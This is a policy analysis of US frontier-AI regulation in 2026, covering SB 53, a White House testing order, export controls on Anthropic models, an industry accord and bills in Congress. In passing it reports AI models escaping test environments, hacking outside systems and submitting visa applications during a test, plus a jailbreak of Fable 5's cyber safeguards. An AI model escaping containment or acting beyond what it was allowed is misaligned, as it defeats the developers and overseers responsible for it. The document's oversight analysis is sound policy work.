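Critics of SB 53 argue, largely correctly, that it lets developers decide what counts as safe. A developer must disclose how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but SB 53 doesn't limit how much risk is acceptable. According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, the bill also "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

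Defenders reply that the law turns public promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived consumers. Now the attorney general can seek a penalty for the breach alone. A company also can't avoid these duties by publishing nothing, because the law requires a framework that addresses all ten subjects.

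As with the EU's Code of Practice, vague wording is hard to enforce, and under SB 53 the developer chooses the wording. A company that promises four weeks of outside biosecurity testing before every release breaks the law if it stops after three. A company that promises "appropriate evaluation" could stop after a day and argue that a day was appropriate. The first company has taken more care but faces more legal risk, so its lawyers have a good reason to recommend the second company's wording.

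A developer can also weaken a promise openly. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but it requires the developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, so journalists and competitors can see what it has given up. This publicity may discourage a company from making small changes quietly, but it is less likely to stop one that believes its rivals are about to overtake it.

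The penalty is also modest. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and a smaller share for larger companies. Penalties for several violations could add up, but a company might reasonably decide that delaying a release would cost more.

SB 53 is still worth having. It gives outsiders a text to check a company's conduct against, makes lying about catastrophic risk illegal, and produces the evidence that Newsom said SB 1047 lacked. Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors also regard it as unfinished, and want California to build up independent testing and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

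Illinois's audits should make it easier to discover when a developer has broken its promises, but they won't strengthen weak ones. That would require minimum standards, such as compulsory tests for each kind of catastrophic risk named in the statute and a rule that some of the testers come from outside the company. California's November recommendations already call for baseline standards. If a state adopted them, an auditor could measure a developer's framework against a public minimum, and the company that had promised "appropriate evaluation" would have to specify how many weeks that evaluation would last.

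## The White House: voluntary testing, export controls and the company accord

Congress has passed no statute for frontier models, so the Trump administration has relied on cooperation and on older laws. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls and outside audits. A company risks no federal fine for declining the tests or breaking the accord, but deliberately defying the export order could have led to criminal charges.

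### Testing before release

The administration had resisted most proposals to regulate AI from its first day. Mondaq, a legal news site, attributes the administration's change of position to models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A New York Times report cited in TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) says the earlier draft would have let companies share their models 14 to 90 days before release.

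Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of developing a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and gave them 60 days to do so. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

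A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that standard. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and they might include banks or electricity companies, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get a similar tool. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how flaws are found and patches distributed.

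The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, which can be much earlier than its public release. Many summaries, including one by PBS, count back from public release instead. If a developer planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's window would open on 1 September at the earliest and close before the banks received the model. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government only a few hours of access.

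The order gives officials no power to stop a release if they dislike what they find. Its section on frontier models expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which is unsurprising because it demanded little of them.

The scheme may be less voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for a contract. TechTarget questions whether they could comfortably refuse. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and suggests that the scheme could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

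### What CAISI tests

The order doesn't name CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It only requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of the standards institute to which CAISI belongs. CAISI's testing agreements are separate from the order and predate it. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to reviews before release, according to the article that TechYes reproduces.

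CAISI's agreements cover more kinds of danger than the order does. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the centre's main concerns, whereas the NSA's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order. CAISI could still test the model if its developer had an agreement and submitted it for testing.

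The firm also expects assessments under the order to draw on CAISI's work, so the two schemes may overlap in practice. The NSA probably knows more about how real attackers break into computers, but CAISI can tell the public more and has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. However, CAISI can't demand access to a model or delay its release, and a developer can leave its agreement. Bills in Congress would give CAISI statutory powers.

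### The August framework

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August (Latham & Watkins, 2026). In *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) writes that the White House met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August to review the finished version. His description matches the order on most points, including the 30 days, the trusted partners and the secret threshold. His account is plausible, but it comes from a personal blog, and the government does not appear to have published the framework.

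Reports of a "classified framework" confuse the benchmarking process, which the order classifies, with the framework, which is the arrangement under which companies take part. The secrecy has a sensible purpose, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might also teach attackers something. Officials may share results with developers, but customers and state regulators cannot check whether a model on sale was above the threshold, or whether its developer ever asked if it was.

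### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees.

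Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by nationality. A Canadian engineer at an American company might share an account with her colleagues, and an internet address doesn't show a user's nationality. That night, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government was apparently concerned about a jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, drawing on Anthropic's public statement, describes a possible method of bypassing Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity work such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

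The legal tool was an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department can send one without first publishing a rule, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia selling its most advanced chips to China without a licence. American export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export order could apply to foreign engineers working in San Francisco. These controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which shields the department's decisions from most court challenges to agency action, although a company can still raise constitutional objections.

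Greenberg Traurig calls the Fable 5 directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The Biden administration had written a rule in January 2025 to control exports of the weights of the largest closed models, but Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply. Customers who type a question into Fable 5 receive an answer but never a copy of the model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) therefore says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it, and reports doubts about whether the laws go that far. Outsiders could not easily settle the question, because the government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it.

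The restrictions seem to have eased in stages. By 30 June, Commerce had authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5, so Commerce must by then have lifted the requirement for that model or licensed the agency to use it. Exactly when the controls on Fable 5 ended is less clear.

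Mayer Brown's account of the letter explains why the episode amounted to licensing in practice. Anthropic formally needed a licence only for foreigners, but it couldn't serve Americans without risking access by foreigners, so it effectively needed the government's permission to offer the models to anyone. The Commerce Department then decided which partners could have them. This is very close to the preclearance that Trump's order had disclaimed ten days earlier. The two documents don't formally conflict, because the order says only that its own section creates no licensing requirement. It doesn't stop Commerce from relying on another law to require a licence.

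### The accord of 29 September

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments. The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of one page of commitments and one of signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to future AI that surpasses human intelligence.

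Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because it is known mainly for selling chips to the others. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the accord, which set no dates for them. The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines in full.

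| Layer | What the companies promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from hacking | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
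| Board committee | Oversee the other three layers through independent directors | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last deadline is less firm than the others, since the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

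The minimum standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own, although the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common ones. If each company does write its own, the audits would have the same weakness as those in Illinois, but they could begin about a year before Illinois requires them.

### If a signatory breaks its promise

The accord contains no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. If Meta had no auditor on 1 January, no federal agency could fine it or take it to court for that reason alone.

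A company that lied about its compliance would face more legal risk. If it told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the statement as a deceptive business practice. False claims about catastrophic risk could also violate California's SB 53. A company could avoid both problems by admitting that it had missed the deadline.

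Private lawsuits are another possibility. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI, based partly on California's computer-crime law, over the Hugging Face attack. In a negligence case, a plaintiff might cite the accord as evidence of what precautions leading developers consider reasonable. That argument would be untested, and a company could reply that it had promised the president these measures voluntarily and owed the plaintiff nothing.

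The strongest pressure is probably political. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leader is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force first told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. The State Department had said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

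The accord's four layers don't include reporting incidents to the government, so the task force was already asking for more than the companies had agreed to. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning is vague, but companies have reason to take it seriously, given what happened in June and the administration's power to award or withhold federal contracts.

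The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that should end in mid-February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's scientific advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The accord leaves room for later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

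### Speed, secrecy and trust

The administration's defenders can point to how quickly it acts. The Commerce Department halted access to Fable 5 three days after launch. The EU's AI Office has responded more slowly to the summer's incidents, and Congress has been slower still. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance has defended working with companies instead of regulating them.

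Flexibility is an advantage in deciding which models to test. The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, so it can cover a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. California's fixed compute threshold would miss such a model, as Anthropic's disclosure about its own models showed. The NSA can also raise or lower its standard as models improve, without new legislation.

These advantages don't justify keeping the grounds for an order secret. Skilled testers can usually get past a model's safeguards, so if one jailbreak is enough to shut down Fable 5, the government could probably shut down almost any frontier model for the same reason. Developers need to know how serious a jailbreak must be to justify an order before they launch a product, as do hospitals before they come to depend on it.

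Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out other motives. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) points out that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March. Commerce may have acted purely on the technical evidence, but the public has no way to tell. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it calls for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

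The accord's terms, by contrast, are public, but they depend on companies restraining themselves even when doing so costs them money. On the day the companies signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have acted on those warnings, so the accord's fourth layer addresses a real problem. But a board also answers to investors, and the accord does not require it to delay a profitable release. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

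A statute could let officials act almost as quickly. An American version of the European Commission's emergency power could let them suspend a model for, say, two weeks. They would then have to give the developer their technical reasons and defend the suspension before a judge, but could still withhold the details of the jailbreak from the public.

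## The frontier AI bills in Congress

Congress had not enacted a comprehensive law on frontier models by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) identified three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their sponsors disagree about whether private auditors or government officials should judge if a model is safe enough. The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, shows how private auditing would work.

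### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the draft ran to 269 pages. It would have required every large frontier developer to hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI, the government's testing centre. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the usual civil-service rates.

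Many safety advocates liked the audits but thought the draft gave up too much by displacing state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. Roll Call (2026) quotes Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying it would turn the floor under state laws into "a federal ceiling". By contrast, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its rules on sharing data.

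On 23 July, the two sponsors introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. The new bill would displace fewer state laws than the draft, but permanently instead of for three years. It would require licensed auditors only for "very large" developers and put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. It also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections.

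These changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in another statement there.

### What the July bill requires

Under the text that went to the U.S. House of Representatives, a large frontier developer may not develop, release or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement names the company's offices, contacts and main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who has owned 5 per cent or more of it at any time in the past five years. This is a registry rather than a licence, because the Under Secretary has no stated power to reject a company with a poor safety record. The penalty for operating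 without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions on AI.

The large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. Most of the subjects it must cover come from California's SB 53, but the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. No California official has this power. The Under Secretary could set strict requirements, such as a minimum period of outside testing, or could simply repeat the statute's general wording.

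Frontier developers of every size must publish a report on each new model no later than its release. They can delay publication if they release a model confidentially for security reasons, but they must still send the report to the Under Secretary on time. Whenever a developer redacts a published document, it must also send the Under Secretary the full version. California's SB 53 gives state officials no express right to see unredacted versions.

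The developer must report incidents to the Commerce Department too. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so the July bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face that California officials decided was not reportable.

Breaking any of these transparency and reporting rules can cost a developer up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that ignored its own framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. The US attorney general can sue, as can state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports.

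### One audit, from licence to consequence

The bill provides for two kinds of outside review, as Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter that supports the bill, explains. The annual compliance audit, like the one in Illinois, checks only whether a large developer follows its own framework. A very large developer must also hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The IVO can therefore object that the company's tests are too easy.

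Suppose the next Congress passed the July text unchanged and it became law on 1 March 2027. For a company that already counted as very large, the calendar might look like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for the Under Secretary's licensing rules |
| 1 December 2027 | The first IVO with room for a client gets its licence (an assumed date) |
| 1 December 2028 | Last day for the company to hire an IVO |
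| 1 June 2029 | First assessment report, if the IVO takes the full six months |
| 15 June 2029 | The company's written reply |
| 22 June 2029 | The IVO's opinion on that reply |
| 1 July 2029 | The company reports to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

To get its licence, the auditing firm has to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary must find that the whole plan is adequate and that the firm is independent of the AI industry. Once hired, the firm can see unredacted documents, interview staff and examine the company's systems, including models that only employees use.

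Suppose the IVO finds that a model could reach the internet through a weak point in the company's test environment. It recommends closing the connection and monitoring the messages the company's AI agents send one another. The company replies that it will add the monitoring but keep the connection, because its researchers need it. The IVO calls this response inadequate.

The Under Secretary now knows about the problem, and so does the public, unless the company has redacted the details for security reasons. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check whether the company has made the changes. But the bill doesn't expressly require the company to follow the IVO's recommendations. The company can be fined for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading officials, but the bill lists no fine for leaving a risk at an unacceptable level, so it isn't clear that the company could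 be fined for keeping the connection.

Two provisions could close part of this gap. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, although the bill doesn't specify the penalty for breaking them. If the company writes the IVO's recommendation into its framework, it must follow that recommendation or face the daily fines.

If the IVO thinks the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. Many serious problems would not meet that standard. For example, a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen a year from now, after they had bought the equipment, may be too dangerous to sell even though it poses no imminent risk today.

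The IVO also applies an unusual standard. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely each is. On a simple reading, a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. The bill doesn't specify how to value deaths or whether the developer's own profits count as benefits, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same model.

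An IVO has some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the company failed to fix it. But the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim can sue only for death or serious injury, and must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade any firm to take the job, but it leaves the regulator to punish careless audits.

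### The emergency power

The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The department can first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. It must normally warn the developer beforehand and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the department must show its evidence. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

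An order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output. Anyone who violates an order risks a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the department has issued a final one. A company could lose its main product for six weeks and never get ordinary judicial review if the department then let the order lapse. Congress could fix this by letting a judge hear the case after, say, two weeks.

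The section would also be the only legal basis on which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If that was the Commerce Department's reason for its June order against Anthropic's Fable 5, then under the section the department would have had to produce its evidence at a hearing and could not have used export controls. If its concern was less serious, the clause would not have applied, and the department could still have used export controls. Officials with weaker evidence of danger could therefore face fewer limits.

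### The November revision and the rival bills

Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models during tests. LegiScan lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

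Trahan published a revised version on 19 November. It keeps the independent auditors but would no longer displace stronger state laws. This concession addresses the safety groups' main objection but may have lost her a partner. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

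Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer followed their November outline of the SAFE AI Act with a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or sold them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without showing that anyone had meant to attack it.

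The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing and other resources go into developing them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They criticise the 18-month wait before most of the act would take effect, though the July FRONTIER text is no faster. If both bills became law on 1 March 2027, most of the SAFE AI Act would apply from September 2028, three months before the FRONTIER text would require the company in the example to hire its IVO.

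Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It combines private auditors with a federal licence that a developer would need before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues compare this to the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison fits the order against Fable 5 better than it fits the administration's voluntary testing scheme.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before selling them. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has more experience with classified testing than most of the Commerce Department does.

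Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board with access to models for 45 days before release, but opponents blocked his bill on 29 September.

That same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that another effort had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had been negotiating a duty of care with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. This legal obligation to take reasonable precautions would be much like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Cruz said he was frustrated that they had no agreement and that the committee couldn't take up a bill before the November election.

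| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses the models | Government control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In House committee | Licensed private auditors, for very large developers | Emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Published by Trahan | Private auditors | Power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards; power to block |
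| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate | Private auditors | Approval needed before release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Senate proposal | Energy Department | Mandatory testing before sale |

### Private auditors or government standards

The main arguments for private auditors are speed and expertise. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". An auditing firm can offer higher salaries, drop an outdated test in a week and hire specialists in biology or hacking as needed. A new federal testing agency would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts. The EU's AI Office, whose model-evaluation unit has 36 people, shows how hard it is to build such a team.

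Safety groups object that private auditing leaves too much power with the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the July bill for letting developers do their own cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a high-risk model. The group credits the bill for its emergency power. But this power applies only to imminent dangers, so the developer still decides whether to release a model that an auditor considers unsafe but not imminently dangerous.

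IVOs may also be lenient because the developers they audit pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Only a few companies are likely to be very large frontier developers, so an IVO that lost one client might lose a third of its income. The July bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. It prohibits payments that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but a developer could still reward a lenient auditor by renewing its contract. The government could prevent this by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on developers. The bill already charges them fees for the registry.

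AI companies worry more about protecting their secrets and about government power over their products. An auditor with access to a company's systems could leak trade secrets or be an easier target for thieves than the company. The July bill lets developers impose security rules on their auditors, such as requiring them to read documents only on company premises.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's own proposal for a system of private evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and could accept payment from the companies they assessed. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The July FRONTIER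 text uses the same thresholds but covers more dangers, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's proposal is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic had to shut off two models in June, so it has an obvious interest in limiting the power to stop models. Clear limits could also protect its competitors and customers from arbitrary orders, but they don't have to be so strict that the power doesn't cover a model capable of helping with a nerve agent.

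Government standards would apply equally to every company, and voters could hold officials responsible for them. But the standards would also give the government more opportunity to favour some companies over others. An administration could use the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth to slow a developer it disliked, or set weak standards to help one it favoured. Officials might also keep an outdated test for years because changing it required a long rulemaking process.

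The government should probably set the minimum standard and leave most of the checking to private auditors, with officials repeating some of the tests. The July bill already authorizes the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. The most useful addition would be a power to order a company to fix a serious weakness before the danger becomes imminent, with a fine for refusing and a quick appeal to a judge.

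### After January 2027

Pending bills will lapse on 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Trahan can then reintroduce the FRONTIER Act as a member of the majority. She will no longer need Obernolte to get it through the House, but his support could still help win over Republican senators and President Trump. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors have published only as a draft, could start the new session with sponsors from both parties.

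In the Senate, Cruz will lose the power to schedule his committee's votes. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who has published principles for AI legislation, would be in line to replace him. Cantwell would then decide whether to take up any agreement between Cruz and Klobuchar. Schiff will be able to push for the MONITOR Act as a member of the majority, and Hawley and Blumenthal can reintroduce their bill with support from both parties.

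Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats can't pass any of these on their own, and the president could veto any that passed. Republicans will be harder to persuade to support licensing than auditing, because President Trump's June order expressly disclaimed licensing, while his September accord included outside audits. If the companies that signed the accord hire their auditors on time, Congress can see how much access the auditors get, and what the companies do about the problems they find, before deciding whether to make such audits compulsory.

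## Whether federal action can override the state laws

Congress could override the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois by passing a statute, but President Trump can't do it by executive order. Since December 2025 his administration has tried to pressure states over their AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal money. The Justice Department has joined one suit, against a Colorado law on discrimination, but does not appear to have sued over any frontier-model law. Proposals in Congress range from overriding most of California's SB 53 to leaving all of it in force.

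### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. In express preemption, Congress states in a statute which state laws it is displacing. Courts then look at what a state law does as well as what it is called. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 case about a California ban on selling meat from animals too sick or injured to walk. A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

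Congress can also displace state law without mentioning it, either because a company can't obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Suppose Congress promised to keep developers' incident reports secret to encourage candid reporting. Federal law would probably override a state law requiring developers to publish the same reports. More rarely, courts find federal rules so thorough that they leave no room for state ones.

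These doctrines give the administration little basis for challenging SB 53, because no federal frontier-model statute conflicts with it. The White House's testing scheme and its accord with developers are voluntary, and a company can take part in both and publish its California reports. If federal secrecy rules covered something in a report, SB 53 would let the company redact it.

The administration's other argument relies on the Constitution and doesn't need a federal statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not favour local businesses or burden trade far more than the local benefits justify. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that some state AI proposals are vulnerable to it. The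 firm concedes that the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

SB 53 would be harder to challenge than the pork law. It treats developers from every state alike, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. A challenger would have a better chance if California tried to penalise a developer with no staff or customers there.

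### The order of 11 December 2025

Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Congress displaced state airline rules by statute, whereas Trump's order relies on litigation and coordination within the executive branch. The Justice Department still has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid, and developers have to obey the law in the meantime.

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), sets out six steps. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, found in a June 2026 commentary that most agencies had missed their deadlines.

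| Step | Due | Position in late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Not published |
| Commerce notice denying some broadband money to listed states | 11 March | Not published |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that require AI to alter truthful output | 11 March | Not published |
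| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| Proposal for a federal statute | No deadline | White House framework released in March |

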